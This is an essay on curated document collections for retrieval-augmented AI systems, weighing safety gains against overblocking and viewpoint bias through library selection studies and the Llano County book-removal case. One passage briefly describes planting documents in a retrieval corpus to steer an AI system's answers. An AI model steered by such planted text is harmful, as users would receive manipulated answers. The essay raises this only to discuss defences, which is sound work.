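# Curated retrieval collections as an AI safety measure, and what they cost

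## What a curated corpus is and why it is used for safety

A curated corpus is a set of documents that someone has chosen for an AI system to search before it answers a question. A hospital might let its chatbot search only the hospital's own leaflets, and a ministry might confine an assistant to official guidance. Limiting the system to vetted documents is meant to reduce false or dangerous answers. But some people ask a reasonable question and get no answer, or get only the side of a dispute favoured by whoever chose the documents.

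Libraries limited what readers could find long before chatbots existed. A librarian decides which books to buy, a parent or an official objects to one, and readers have whatever remains. Choosing which documents an AI system can use is a similar restriction, but only a partial one, because a language model has already learned from a great deal of text in training. Developers can therefore also restrict the training data or use filters. A restricted-knowledge system is any AI system whose developers keep some knowledge from it by any of these means.

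### How a system answers from documents

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, learns from an enormous body of text during training and can later state much of what it learned without looking anything up. This built-in knowledge has gaps and goes out of date, and a model often fills a gap with a plausible invention, which researchers call a hallucination. Brown, Roman and Devereux (2025), in *A Systematic Literature Review of Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, name invented facts, outdated knowledge and specialist questions as the weaknesses that retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) addresses. A RAG system first finds documents relevant to the question, and the language model then writes its answer from them.

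*Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020) gave the method its name. The paper's retrieval corpus, the set of documents the system may search, was all of Wikipedia as of December 2018, split into 21 million passages of about 100 words. One component converted the question and every passage into lists of numbers and picked the passages whose numbers best matched the question's. A language model then wrote the answer. Part of the appeal was that an operator could update the system's answers by swapping in a newer set of documents, without retraining the model.

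An, Zhang and Dredze (2025), in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, give a compact notation for the process, slightly simplified here:

1. A user asks a question, q.
2. The retriever, the part of the system that ranks documents, compares q with the documents in the corpus.
3. It passes the best k of them to the language model. Call this small set D; k is often five or ten.
4. The operator has written an instruction, i, such as "You should only use the following documents."
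5. The model, G, takes in the instruction, the documents and the question together and produces the answer: r = G(i, D, q).

Without retrieval, D drops out and the answer depends on the question, some other instruction and the model's built-in knowledge.

Nishisako, Higashi and Wakao (2025), in *Reducing Hallucinations and Trade-Offs in Responses in Generative AI Chatbots*, built a cancer chatbot on the public information website of Japan's National Cancer Center. In one test question (q), someone living in Sapporo's Kita Ward asks which hospital a friend with bile duct cancer should go to. The retriever searched the centre's pages for relevant text (D). The instruction (i) told the model to answer from that text and to say so if it did not know. The model answered (r) that the text contained no information about hospitals in Kita Ward. The same model without any documents confidently listed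 hospitals, including one that does not exist.

Refusing to answer is better here than naming a fictitious hospital, but the friend still doesn't know where to go. With an older model, the chatbot's refusal also included a note that a cancer consultation centre could help find a hospital, which seems like an easy improvement.

### Where a developer can impose a limit

The earliest way to keep knowledge out of a model is to remove documents from its training data, as some developers have tried with texts on dangerous biology. Adding the knowledge back later requires more training.

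The corpus is much easier to alter than the model, G. If an operator deletes a page tonight, the system cannot retrieve it tomorrow. But the deletion does not change G, which retains any of the same facts it learned in training.

Curation also happens, less obviously, in the retriever's ranking. If the retriever passes only the top ten documents to the model, a document that always ranks eleventh never influences an answer, even though it is in the corpus. Some designs use ranking deliberately. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes one that gives more weight to credible sources. Somebody has to decide which sources are credible, and an outsider couldn't detect that decision by inspecting the list of documents.

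Finally, a developer can add a content filter, a separate classifier that blocks questions or answers it flags as harmful. The filter can block harmful answers that draw on the model's built-in knowledge, which no choice of documents can do. But it has to instantly classify whatever wording a user types, whereas a curator can spend a week on a document.

### What people hope to prevent

False answers are the everyday reason for curating a corpus, and the cancer chatbot gives a fair idea of the exchange involved. Nishisako and colleagues put 62 questions in Japanese to several versions of it. The results for the versions running on GPT-4, an OpenAI model, were:

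| What the chatbot could search | Questions answered | Answers with false or medically risky statements |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The cancer centre's website | 22 | 0 |
| Top Google results | 30 | 8 |
| Nothing | 62 | 23 |

Retrieval alone did not solve the problem; the quality of the documents also mattered. With Google as the source, more than a quarter of the answers contained a bad statement, and Nishisako and colleagues suspect that the web pages were at fault. The chatbot with no documents gave 39 answers in which the reviewers found no such statement, though some were vague, while the curated one gave at most 22. But a patient could not have told those 39 answers from the 23 in which the reviewers did find one.

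The figure of 22 out of 62 is a poor guide to how often a real patient would get no answer, because the researchers deliberately picked half the questions from topics the website did not cover. The chatbot's failure to answer 9 of the 31 questions that the website did cover is more informative. These tests were done in 2024 on models that are now old, and one person did most of the grading, so the direction of the result is more reliable than its exact size.

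Planted documents are a second worry. If a system searches the open web, or any collection to which outsiders can add, someone can steer its answers without touching the model by writing a page designed to be retrieved. Of the 64 papers on attacks that Xu and colleagues reviewed, 42 begin by tampering with the stored documents, while only 4 of the 56 papers on defences concentrate on protecting documents at that stage. These counts don't measure how often such attacks happen, but they do suggest that checking documents before they enter the corpus, an obvious precaution, has had surprisingly little study. The protection depends on how good the checking is, and a curator who admits a whole website also admits whatever its owner posts there later.

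A curated corpus can also exclude dangerous instructions, such as how to make a weapon, so that a model cannot retrieve them from it. This protection is limited, since An and colleagues found that a model's answers can be unsafe even when the documents it retrieves are safe.

The oldest example of curation for safety is a service for children. Around 2000, some internet providers sold families a service that opened only pages its staff had reviewed and approved. *Youth, Pornography, and the Internet*, a 2002 National Academies study of ways to protect young people online, calls this content-limited access. It is a direct forerunner of the curated corpus. The study judged that it gave children the strongest protection of any filtering method, by shutting out everything questionable. It suited families whose children's needs were fairly predictable. Such services had thousands or tens of thousands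 of subscribers, which was a small share of the market even then.

### Why "only use these documents" is not a lock

The instruction i is text that the model processes along with the rest of its input. Nothing in r = G(i, D, q) switches off what G learned in training. Nobody can obtain a model that has language but no knowledge of the world, and the model needs both to use the documents. Before it can use a page about bile duct cancer, it has to know what a bile duct is and how to write a Japanese sentence.

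The first RAG system could draw on what its language model had learned in training as well as on the passages it retrieved. Lewis and colleagues found that when none of the retrieved passages contained the answer to a test question, the model still answered correctly 11.8% of the time, where a system that could only copy out a span of text would have scored zero. In another test, the model wrote a quiz clue about Hemingway. Once it had produced the first word or so of a book title, it relied less on any particular passage, and the underlying language model could finish the title with no passages at all.

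An and colleagues measured the same thing more directly. They asked each model 445 harmless factual questions, gave it five random Wikipedia paragraphs in place of relevant ones, and told it to use only the documents. A model that complied fully should have got nothing right. Some models followed the instruction far better than others. Microsoft's Phi-3-Medium answered 28.8% correctly and Meta's Llama-2-70B 21.1%, compared with 1.9% for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.3% for the smaller Llama-3-8B. A low score is evidence of compliance rather than ignorance, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet surely had many of those answers in its built-in knowledge.

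A model's tendency to rely on its training is easiest to notice when the documents contradict what it learned. *Faithfulness-QA* (2026), which presents a dataset for training models to stick to their documents, cites earlier measurements in which even leading models frequently ignored the retrieved text in such conflicts. This is a problem for anyone who curates a corpus to correct something. If a hospital updates a dose in its leaflet, the chatbot may retrieve the right page and still give the old dose.

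### Overblocking and underblocking

Any limit makes two kinds of mistake. Overblocking is withholding legitimate material, and underblocking is letting harmful material through. The terms come from the debate over internet filters, where the National Academies study also distinguishes overblocking from a policy that is too broad. A filter that blocks a page on beaver dams because "beaver" is also slang has made an error, and the person who set the rule would agree. But if a school has banned the subject of drugs and its filter blocks a student's search about marijuana, the filter has worked as intended, and the student's objection is to the school's policy.

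The cancer chatbot left 40 questions unanswered. The website covered 9 of them, so failing to answer those was an error. The other 31 went unanswered because of the choice of corpus, and no repair to the retriever would change that.

*Calculating Error Rates For Filtering Software* (Resnick, Hansen and Richardson, 2004) distinguishes two measures of overblocking that people often confuse: the share of legitimate items that a filter blocks, and the share of blocked items that were legitimate. The two can differ widely.

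Suppose users ask a system 10,000 questions, 100 of them harmful, and some limit stops 90% of the harmful questions and 5% of the rest. It stops 90 harmful questions and lets 10 through, but it also stops 495 of the 9,900 legitimate ones. Overblocking is 5% by the first measure, the share of legitimate questions that are stopped. By the second measure, the share of stopped questions that are legitimate, it is 495 out of 585, or 85%.

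Nothing about the limit has to change for that second figure to move. It depends on how common harmful questions are. With the same limit and the same 10,000 questions:

| Harmful questions asked | Harmful questions stopped | Legitimate questions stopped | Legitimate share of all stops |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 9 | about 500 | 98% |
| 100 | 90 | 495 | 85% |
| 1,000 | 900 | 450 | 33% |
| 5,000 | 4,500 | 250 | 5% |

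If p is the proportion of questions that are harmful, and the limit stops 5% of legitimate questions and 90% of harmful ones, the legitimate share of all stops is 0.05(1 − p) / [0.05(1 − p) + 0.9p]. This share falls below half only when p rises above about 5%. If one question in a hundred is harmful, the limit would have to stop fewer than 1% of legitimate questions before most of its stops were correct. That is hard to achieve, and for dangers as rare as one question in a million it is hopeless. A developer might reasonably accept a limit that mostly stops legitimate questions if the few harmful ones could lead to mass death, but not if they could lead only to a rude poem.

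The mix of questions in a test matters for the same reason. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026), an evaluation of a filter for AI models, uses 720 harmful prompts and 250 benign ones. On that mix, the hypothetical limit above would look very good, because only about 2% of the questions it blocked would be legitimate. The evaluation reports a separate rate for each kind of prompt, so the mix doesn't distort its results. Its rate for harmful prompts counts any reply that gets through, even one that contains nothing dangerous, so it may overstate underblocking.

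Two measures of a filter's mistakes were at issue in a court case about filters in American public libraries, and they are easily confused. A researcher named Edelman presented 6,777 blocked websites, and by one estimate about two-thirds of them should have been open. Edelman had tested more than 500,000 addresses to find them, and Resnick and colleagues estimate that the filters may have blocked under 1% of the acceptable ones. Both figures can be right, because the first is a share of the blocked sites and the second is a share of the acceptable sites. The low figure describes what an ordinary user encounters, while the high one matters to someone under suspicion for having tried to open a blocked page.

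AI developers are now making these trade-offs on live systems. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic cut the biology blocks on its model Claude Fable 5 by about 85% because too many were false alarms. The model still blocks work such as virology and toxicology, which can serve medicine or weapons, so legitimate virologists are still blocked, now by policy rather than by mistake.

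### Four questions about any restriction

The institution that offers a curated collection is often not the one that decides what goes into it. When the National Academies' committee visited schools and libraries, it found that even those that adjusted their filters started from the vendor's list. Vendors had good reason to block too much, because their customers heard far more complaints about pages that got through than about pages wrongly blocked.

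Bias enters most obviously through the choice of documents, which affects viewpoint balance, the degree to which a collection or an answer represents the competing positions on a disputed question. Ranking can also bias an answer drawn from a balanced collection. Error rates can differ by topic too. In a study of health searches, Resnick and colleagues found quite different error rates for "condom" and "gay" than for "depression" and "breast cancer", which a single average would have hidden.

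To find out which harm a curated corpus reduces, and by how much, researchers need to compare the system with an unrestricted version of it, as in the cancer study. Counting blocked questions isn't enough to determine either.

The hardest question to answer is what access users lose, because people seldom complain about documents they never knew existed. When a system refuses a request, the user at least learns that something is missing. The National Academies' committee observed that a filtered search engine leaves out the unwanted links, so the user cannot tell that anything has been removed.

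## How librarians choose books, and what school shelves hold

Librarians leave out far more books than they buy, because no library has the money or the space for everything. In *Not Censorship But Selection* (1953), the American librarian Lester Asheim asked when leaving a book out amounts to censorship. Librarians still cite his answer, and much of it applies to anyone who chooses documents for an AI system.

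### Asheim's test

Asheim imagined a reader who wants James Joyce's *Ulysses* and can't get it. The result for the reader is the same whether customs officers stopped the book at the border, a pressure group forced it off the shelf, or the librarian decided not to buy it. Some librarians pointed out in their defense that they controlled only their own building, but Asheim didn't think this was enough, since in many towns the library was the only real source of books. He also didn't let them blame the budget, because they had standards and would have turned down some books even if money were no problem.

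The standards for judging books don't distinguish librarians from censors either. Asheim considered the author's sincerity, literary quality, the likely effect on readers and the customs of the community, and found that censors could appeal to all of them. People tend to find sincerity and good writing in books they already agree with.

He argued that selectors and censors differ in how they apply the standards. A selector looks for reasons to keep a book and lets its strengths outweigh small faults, while a censor looks for reasons to reject it. Hardly any book is flawless, so the censor's approach can destroy much that is worth having. The selector also judges the book as a whole, while a censor may condemn a long novel for one word. The selector considers what is in the book rather than the author's politics or nationality. Above all, the selector wants to give readers more points of view.

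Asheim, himself a librarian, argued that a librarian who rejects a book to avoid trouble is censoring it, even if the wish to keep a job is understandable. The American Library Association's *Diverse and Inclusive Collections*, last amended in 2025, has the same rule.

### When nobody can see the motive

All this depends on motive, which a reader can't see from a gap on the shelf. Asheim raised this objection himself and replied that losing a leg to a surgeon who is saving your life is different from losing it to a sadist, though the leg is gone either way. But the patient knows that someone operated, while a reader who doesn't find a book seldom knows whether anyone considered buying it.

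Asheim conceded that people flatter themselves about their motives, so one has to check what they say against what they do. Interviews with librarians suggest that he was right to worry. For *Ex Post Facto Self-Censorship*, Dawkins (2017) asked 49 school librarians in North and South Carolina about a time when someone questioned a book. She expected to hear about formal challenges, but many of the librarians told her that they had removed books themselves, often before anyone had complained. Some called it weeding, the routine removal of worn or outdated books, and the catalogue doesn't distinguish books weeded out of fear from those weeded for wear. Others blacked out words, sent a book to a school for older children, or moved it to the teachers' section. In almost every case, they knew that a reconsideration procedure existed but didn't use it.

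The fear has some basis. *Algorithms in the Stacks* (2025), a study of library collections, reports that even before the 2024 election, conservative state governments had threatened librarians with $5,000 penalties or jail for distributing "harmful materials to minors". A librarian who never buys the book has even less to explain, and Weissbord and McGreal (1990) observe that efficient censors meet little or no public opposition.

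A collection may also be narrow without anyone having censored it. Publishers habitually judge a proposed book against comparable earlier titles. *Of acquisitions and interference*, an essay on the freedom to read, argues that this habit reproduces racial inequality in publishing and so limits what readers can get, even if nobody intends to interfere with them. Asheim's test is of little use in such cases because there is no bad motive to find.

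I think the best reply is to look at many decisions together, because one missing book is evidence of almost nothing. If a librarian keeps rejecting books on one side of a dispute for faults they forgive on the other, an outsider can find the pattern, as long as the criteria and the reasons are on record. Osburn (1990), in *Impact of Collection Management Practices on Intellectual Freedom*, argues that a written policy makes the librarian accountable in this way, but admits that the usual criteria are also possible grounds for censorship. He distinguishes selection from censorship by whether the librarian applies the whole policy or only the part that excludes an unwelcome book. *Line between selection, non selection and censorship of material*, a study of public library selectors, suggests choosing books in teams as a practical safeguard.

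This reply defends Asheim's distinction only where records exist, and few people record the books they never considered buying. Even without records, the distinction is still good advice for the person choosing books.

Asheim's test also applies to restrictions on online material. In *Lester Asheim in Cyberspace*, Pinnell-Stephens (2002) argues that choosing good websites for readers is selection, but installing a filter is censorship, because the filter's purpose is to keep things out and the library can't inspect the vendor's list. By the same reasoning, a hospital that gathers its best leaflets for a chatbot is selecting. A developer who removes documents because users might do harm with them is closer to Asheim's censor, who distrusts the reader. Asheim noted that there was almost no evidence on whether books harm their readers, and that censors could use this uncertainty to argue for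 caution. Researchers have less need to guess when the harm is a false medical answer, because they can count false answers.

### What a selection policy would require of a corpus

The American Library Association's *Selection Criteria*, a 2018 guide, recommends that every library have a written selection policy, that its governing board approve it and that the library revise it regularly. The guide includes sample lists of criteria for public, school and academic libraries. In the public library version, an item can be acceptable without meeting all of them. The association wrote these lists for libraries, but most of the criteria have a fairly clear equivalent for a document corpus:

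| Criterion in a library policy | What it would require of a corpus |
| --- | --- |
| Authority | Record who wrote each document and why they are a reliable source on the subject |
| Accuracy | Have someone who knows the subject check the text before it goes in |
| Currency | Date every document and remove superseded versions, so that the retriever can't find last year's dose |
| Suitability for the audience | Separate or label documents for different users, such as patients and doctors |
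| Community needs and readers' requests | Review the questions the system failed to answer, and add documents that would answer them |
| Relation to the existing collection | Remove near-duplicates, which could take up every place in the retriever's top ten |
| Diverse points of view | List the main positions on each disputed question and check that the retriever can find a document for each |
| The work as a whole | Judge the full document, without rejecting it for one word or passage |
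| Cost | Budget for licences, or accept that free sources will dominate |

Librarians' practice of judging a work as a whole is the hardest to carry over to retrieval collections, because RAG systems commonly split documents into short passages. A curator may approve a history book after reading all of it, but the model may receive only a paragraph stating a view that the author refutes in the next chapter.

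The sample public library policy also includes a disclaimer that choosing an item doesn't mean endorsing its viewpoint. This is easy to believe of a book with its author's name on the cover, but much less so when a chatbot restates a document in its own words under a hospital's logo. The hospital therefore has more reason than a library to check accuracy.

A policy should cover removals too. The American Library Association's *Evaluating Library Collections* allows removing books for reasons such as inaccuracy, age, budget and lack of use, but forbids removing a book because someone may find it objectionable. A corpus operator could follow the same rule by logging each deletion with its reason, which would take a minute.

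Actual selection policies are less complete than the model ones. *Are Public School Libraries Accomplishing Their Mission?* (McCluskey, 2023) summarises a 2021 study of 99 American school districts by Dawkins and Emily Eidson. Dawkins and Eidson could find no selection policy for 19 districts. Of the policies they found, 73% stated who was responsible for choosing, and slightly more than half of those named a library employee. So only about 30 of the 99 districts had a findable policy that put a library employee in charge. The other policies named the superintendent, the school board or someone else, or didn't say who was responsible.

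### Eleven titles in 348 schools

McCluskey, who works at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, studied whether school libraries stock both sides of an argument about race and American history. His team randomly selected 200 ordinary public school districts. They usually picked one middle school and one high school in each district, and searched the schools' online catalogues for 11 titles in print, electronic or audio form.

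Four of the titles counted as liberal. Three were versions of *Stamped*, Ibram X. Kendi's history of racist ideas, and the fourth was Ta-Nehisi Coates's *Between the World and Me*. Seven counted as conservative. Five were *Rush Revere* children's stories by the radio host Rush Limbaugh, and the other two were *Woke Racism* by John McWhorter and *Cynical Theories* by Helen Pluckrose and James Lindsay. McCluskey used these labels for convenience, and the writers might not accept them.

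| Titles available to the school | Schools | Share of 348 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Liberal only | 133 | 38% |
| Conservative only | 16 | 5% |
| Both | 21 | 6% |
| None of the 11 | 178 | 51% |

The figures here count schools. The sample included 408 schools in 200 districts, and 348 of those schools had a library that the public could search online. Some schools shared a library, so one shelf could count twice. The 133 with only liberal books are schools, not districts. The Cato Institute wrongly reported in an article that 44% of students had access to the liberal books, when 44% is the share of schools.

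Much of the gap comes from one book, *Stamped: Racism, Antiracism, and You*, a version for readers aged 12 to 18 that was available in 135 schools. It sold well, came with a guide for teachers, and had no conservative counterpart on the list for the same ages. Its publisher had also arranged in 2021 to give school libraries free digital and audio copies, and accepting a free copy is weak evidence of a library's politics.

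McCluskey's better evidence comes from the books for adults. *Stamped from the Beginning*, which has 590 pages, was in 28 schools. *Woke Racism*, which has 201, was in one, although it ranked higher on Amazon and *Kirkus*, a review journal that librarians consult, had reviewed it favourably. *Stamped from the Beginning* had been out five years longer, which explains some of the difference but perhaps not all of it. *Booklist*, the American Library Association's review journal, had reviewed all four liberal titles but only one of the seven conservative ones, so a librarian who relied on reviews in good faith would have bought more of the liberal books.

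His counts imply that 21 of the 154 schools with a liberal title (14%) also had a conservative one, compared with 16 of the 194 schools without a liberal title (8%). If individual librarians were buying one side and shutting out the other, the first percentage should have been lower than the second. It is probably higher because bigger libraries buy more of everything. The imbalance exists mainly because the conservative titles are rare everywhere, which could result from a lean across the profession, the reviewers, publishers' marketing, or the choice of titles.

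McCluskey thinks all of these played a part, including librarians' bias. He acknowledges that eleven mostly nonfiction titles can't represent a library, and that his team may have missed conservative books on race that schools hold. His evidence on librarians' politics is also thin. In one analysis of political donations, 91% of library directors who gave money gave to Democrats, but donors are the most politically active members of any profession.

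The short list is one explanation for the 51% of schools with none of the books, and librarians' caution is another. He cites a 2022 *School Library Journal* survey in which 33% of school librarians said they had decided against buying a book because of how parents might react.

A blog post, *Conservatives Censor Where It Counts*, reached a similar conclusion from a worldwide library catalogue. The least widely held of the ten most challenged books of 2021 was in 1,511 libraries, while the most widely held contemporary conservative children's book in the comparison was in 718. This comparison is weaker than McCluskey's because people can only challenge books that a library owns, so a list of challenged books is bound to favour titles that many libraries bought.

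### 6,631 schools and their neighbours

Slungaard Mumma (2024), in *Politics and Children's Books*, studied how library collections varied by location across far more schools. In spring 2022, she searched the catalogues of 5,240 elementary and middle schools and 1,391 high schools in 48 states for hundreds of titles, including fiction. Her lists covered books with LGBTQ content, books on race or abortion, Christian fiction, and the Dr. Seuss titles withdrawn in 2021 over racist imagery. She measured a community's conservatism by Donald Trump's margin over Joe Biden in 2020.

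School libraries in conservative areas had fewer of the LGBTQ, race and abortion titles and more of the Christian fiction and discontinued Dr. Seuss books. *Politics and school libraries* (2023), the researcher's own summary for the Brookings Institution, gives the size of the differences after allowing for the size of the library, how fast it bought books and the number of pupils. For each standard deviation of extra conservatism, roughly the gap between a middling community and a clearly conservative one, a high school was 3.2 percentage points less likely to have a listed title on race, compared with an average of 16%, and 4 points less likely to have a listed LGBTQ title, compared with an average of about 31%.

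These differences are moderate. Even in the most conservative areas, at least 94% of high schools had one or more titles from each of the three controversial lists. In the most conservative counties, 70% of elementary and middle schools had an LGBTQ title, compared with 78% overall.

School library collections also varied with state law. In states that had restricted teaching about race, libraries were 3.5 percentage points less likely (46% relative to the average) to have *The 1619 Project*, a book that puts slavery at the centre of American history. In states that had restricted how schools discuss gender and sexuality, elementary and middle schools were 2.3 points less likely to have an LGBTQ title, a figure she first published as 3.6 and later corrected. Both estimates adjust for local voting, but states that pass such laws may differ in other ways, and she describes the results as correlations.

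She then looked for a chilling effect, in which a dispute over some books makes librarians wary of buying others. In October 2022 she searched the high schools again, for 65 recent LGBTQ titles. Schools in districts that had faced book challenges the year before were 0.55 percentage points less likely to have such a title, even after she accounted for how many older LGBTQ books they held. That is a 55% drop, but from an average of only 1%, and the estimate is based on 82 schools in 43 districts. She calls the evidence suggestive. If the effect is real, librarians could be passing over more books than challengers remove.

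Neighbourhood wealth made a larger difference than many of these political factors. High schools in wealthy neighbourhoods had nearly twice as many recent young-adult bestsellers as those in poor ones, 18.6 against 9.4 from the same list. In poor districts, tight budgets may keep more books off the shelves than anyone's opinions do.

### Whether the two studies conflict

McCluskey compared different books across the whole country and found one group more common than the other. A nationwide gap suggests a nationwide cause, which could be librarians' training, their politics or the review journals they share. Slungaard Mumma compared the same books in different places. That comparison cancels out whatever the whole profession has in common and leaves only local influences: voters, parents, school boards and state law.

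McCluskey's data contain both patterns. The young-adult *Stamped* was in 51% of schools in counties that Biden won and 33% in counties that Trump won, so local politics made a difference. Yet even in the Trump counties, more schools had it than had a *Rush Revere* book. Slungaard Mumma's data contain a hint of the national gap too. McCluskey cites her finding that elementary and middle schools in the most conservative districts averaged 3.1 LGBTQ titles and 1.6 Christian fiction titles. The Cato Institute described her work as possible evidence of an overall left-leaning bias, though such bias wasn't her main subject.

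McCluskey searched for 11 controversial titles and found none of them in about half of his schools. The other researcher searched only high schools, for 100 titles with LGBTQ content, and found some in nearly every school. These differences may explain why the studies also seem to disagree about whether schools stock controversial books at all.

I trust the local pattern more. A comparison of liberal and conservative books depends heavily on which ones the researcher picks, and a different seven conservative titles might have shrunk or widened McCluskey's gap. Comparing the same list across communities avoids most of that problem, but it doesn't explain why the shelves differ. A librarian in a conservative town may be serving local taste, avoiding a fight, or buying what they themselves like.

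### Balance across a collection

Most of McCluskey's 11 titles are one-sided, but a library has no reason to reject them for that. *Stamped* and *Woke Racism* each make a case, and a reader who can borrow both can follow the dispute. A collection can be balanced as a whole without requiring each book to present the competing positions fairly, as a good encyclopedia article does. That requirement would exclude most polemics, memoirs and political classics, along with the strongest statement of almost every view.

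Librarians generally aim for a balanced collection, though not for equal numbers of books on each side. The American Library Association's *Politics in American Libraries*, amended in 2025, describes a balanced collection as one with a variety of perspectives around each issue. By that standard, McCluskey's 133 schools haven't necessarily failed, since they might own other books that disagree with Kendi. But the standard is so loose that it is hard to imagine a library clearly failing it. McCluskey also complains that writing on diversity in libraries mostly concerns the identities of authors and characters. The complaint has some merit, because authors from many backgrounds can still share the same opinion on an issue such as taxes.

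Osburn distinguishes balance from diversity, which people often confuse. A collection that covers forty positions is diverse, but it is unbalanced if most of them are from the left. Two books on each side of a single dispute make a balanced collection that isn't diverse. A librarian who pursued diversity without limit could justify buying nearly everything, since almost any book adds something. A demand for balance can keep good books out, because it gives a librarian a respectable reason to reject one on the side that already has more.

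Balance across a collection protects an AI system less than it protects a library reader, who can see the neighbouring books, because the retriever passes only a few documents to the model. Suppose a corpus has 100 documents on a disputed question, 90 on one side and 10 on the other, and the retriever picks five at random. All five will come from the larger side 58% of the time. Even with 50 documents on each side, all five will come from the same side 6% of the time. Real retrievers don't pick at random, and a question phrased in one side's vocabulary may well bring back mostly that side's documents. Using documents that are each internally balanced would avoid this, but the collection would lose what a library gains from books that argue a position. A curator who prefers one-sided documents has to check that the answers are balanced, as well as the corpus.

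## Llano County: removing books from a public library

A request to remove a book from a library is called a challenge, and the procedure for deciding it is called reconsideration. In 2021, officials in Llano County, Texas, removed 17 books from a public library and gave readers no way to appeal. Some readers sued, and in 2025 a federal appeals court ruled that they had no constitutional right to contest the removals.

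### How reconsideration usually works

The American Library Association's *Formal Reconsideration* defines a challenge as a written document that lists concerns about an item and reasons to reconsider its place in the library. A sample form from New Jersey, *Request for Reconsideration of Library Material*, is only for residents of the library's town or county. It asks whether they have read the entire work, and tells those who haven't to do so first.

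A committee then considers the book. Under the Louttit Library's *Reconsideration of Library Materials Procedure*, the staff who buy books collect professional reviews, read the work if they don't know it, and decide according to the library's selection policy. The director tells the person who complained what the staff decided. One weakness is that the buyers are judging their own purchases. A school procedure, also called *Formal Reconsideration*, requires the committee to meet within ten school days and every member to read the whole work before voting. The report form in the American Library Association's *Guidelines for Reconsideration Committees* has a space for the committee's reasons, including those of members who disagreed.

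The American Library Association's *Statement of Policy* advises libraries to keep a challenged book in place until the full procedure is over, and never to remove one on a single employee's authority. People who want to keep the book and people who want it removed can both appeal to the library's board. Florida's HB 1069 did nearly the opposite for school libraries. According to *Penguin Random House LLC, et al. v. Gibson, et al*, a case page from the free-speech group FIRE, schools had five days to remove any book that a parent or resident identified as describing sexual conduct. One objection could take a book away from every pupil. A district court blocked the law.

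Skipping the procedure can also count against officials in court. The New York Civil Liberties Union's *Model Policy for the Reconsideration of Curricular Materials* (2023) cites two 1995 cases in which judges treated a school board's disregard of its own rules as a sign of improper motives.

### Seventeen books

Llano County has about 21,000 people and three library branches. The dissent in the Fifth Circuit's *Little v. Llano County* (2025) gives the fullest account of the removals.

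In the summer of 2021, a group of residents objected to seven children's picture books with titles such as *Larry the Farting Leprechaun*. Two of the residents kept borrowing the books so that nobody else could. Amber Milum, the library director, had bought the books because she thought children would enjoy them. The county judge, who leads the county's governing body, and one of its commissioners told her to take them off the shelves, and she did.

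That autumn, a Texas legislator sent school districts a list of about 850 books, mostly on race or sexuality. Residents checked which of these the public library had. One resident sent the results to the county judge and called the books "pornographic filth". The judge told Milum to remove any book that showed sexual activity or "questionable nudity". Within a week of getting the residents' list, she had removed eight of the books on it without reading any of them. They included *Caste*, Isabel Wilkerson's book on American racism, and a history of the Ku Klux Klan. The other two of the 17 were a sex-education book for children aged ten and up and Maurice Sendak's *In the Night Kitchen*, which has drawings of a naked toddler.

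One librarian refused to remove books, calling it censorship. Milum later fired her for insubordination, among other reasons. The commissioners replaced the library's board with one that included several of the people who had complained. The new board required its approval for every purchase and closed its meetings to the public.

In *Brief in Opposition*, the county's Supreme Court filing, Mitchell describes the removals as ordinary weeding. The county discarded nearly 8,000 books in about 13 months, and Milum swore that she alone had chosen the 17, using standard criteria such as damage, age and low use. The county judge said that by "pull" he had meant only a temporary removal for review. Mitchell also argues that Milum could hardly have objected to the views in books she hadn't read. But not having read them also means that she hadn't judged them as whole works.

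The total of 8,000 is weak evidence for the county, because Milum admitted in court that a resident's list had prompted her to review the books on it. The head librarian testified that 11 of the 17 removals broke the county's weeding rules, and the county's lawyers chose not to cross-examine her.

### From the injunction to the Supreme Court

Seven library users sued in April 2022. On March 30, 2023, federal district judge Robert Pitman found that the officials had probably wanted to keep readers from views they disliked. He gave the county 24 hours to return the books, and ordered it to list them in the catalogue and remove nothing more while the case continued. In June 2024, a three-judge panel of the Fifth Circuit, the appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, upheld the order for only eight of the books. One judge would have protected all 17, one eight, and one none.

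The full court reheard the case and reversed the order on May 23, 2025, by 10 to 7. All ten judges in the majority held that readers can't use a right to receive information to challenge a public library's removal of books. Only seven also held that a library's choices are the government's own speech, so that part isn't binding precedent, as the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2025) pointed out. Some later reports still describe that part as the court's ruling. The majority decided that the officials' motives made no legal difference, so there was no trial to establish them.

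On December 8, 2025, the Supreme Court declined to hear the case without giving a reason. Publishers Weekly reported that the ruling therefore stands in the three states. Declining to hear a case doesn't mean the justices agree with the lower court.

### Is a collection the government's own speech?

The First Amendment lets a government express its own views without giving equal time to opposing ones. Judge Kyle Duncan, who wrote the main opinion, argued that a library expresses a view by choosing books, much as a museum does by choosing paintings. The library is saying that these books are worth reading. He relied on a 2009 case in which the Supreme Court let a city decide which donated monuments to put in its park.

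Duncan also quoted a Texas manual that tells librarians to discard books with biased or outdated ideas about race and gender. Librarians who follow that advice have to judge viewpoints, which weakens the claim that weeding is neutral maintenance.

The Eighth Circuit, which covers Iowa, had rejected the government speech argument in August 2024, as Education Week (2024) reported. It reasoned that if a library's books were government speech, the government would be babbling incoherently, since the books contradict each other. Duncan replied that the message is in the selection rather than in the books, and that nobody thinks a museum contradicts itself by showing both Rembrandt and Warhol. This is a fair answer, but it makes the message so vague that almost any removal would fit it, including one made for party advantage. When a judge asked whether a library could remove every book about hunting,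 the county's lawyer said he believed the Speech Clause would allow it. He hoped politics would prevent it, but politics offers little protection to readers of unpopular books.

The readers' lawyers also gave an awkward answer when they maintained that a librarian can't remove a former Klan leader's book on the ground that she dislikes its claim that black people are inferior.

### The right to receive information, and *Pico*

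The Supreme Court has recognised a right to receive information since 1943, when it struck down a city's ban on handing out leaflets door to door. The Fifth Circuit majority observed that in such cases the government had come between private people, and that none of the cases required it to supply anything. Judge Stephen Higginson, writing for the seven dissenters, replied that the readers weren't asking for that. He argued that the county couldn't remove the Klan history in order to suppress its ideas, though it didn't have to buy the book or keep it forever.

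Both sides claimed support from *Board of Education v. Pico*, a 1982 Supreme Court case about a New York school board that had removed nine books, including *Slaughterhouse-Five* and Richard Wright's *Black Boy*. Five of the nine justices ruled for the students and sent the case back for trial, but no opinion had a majority.

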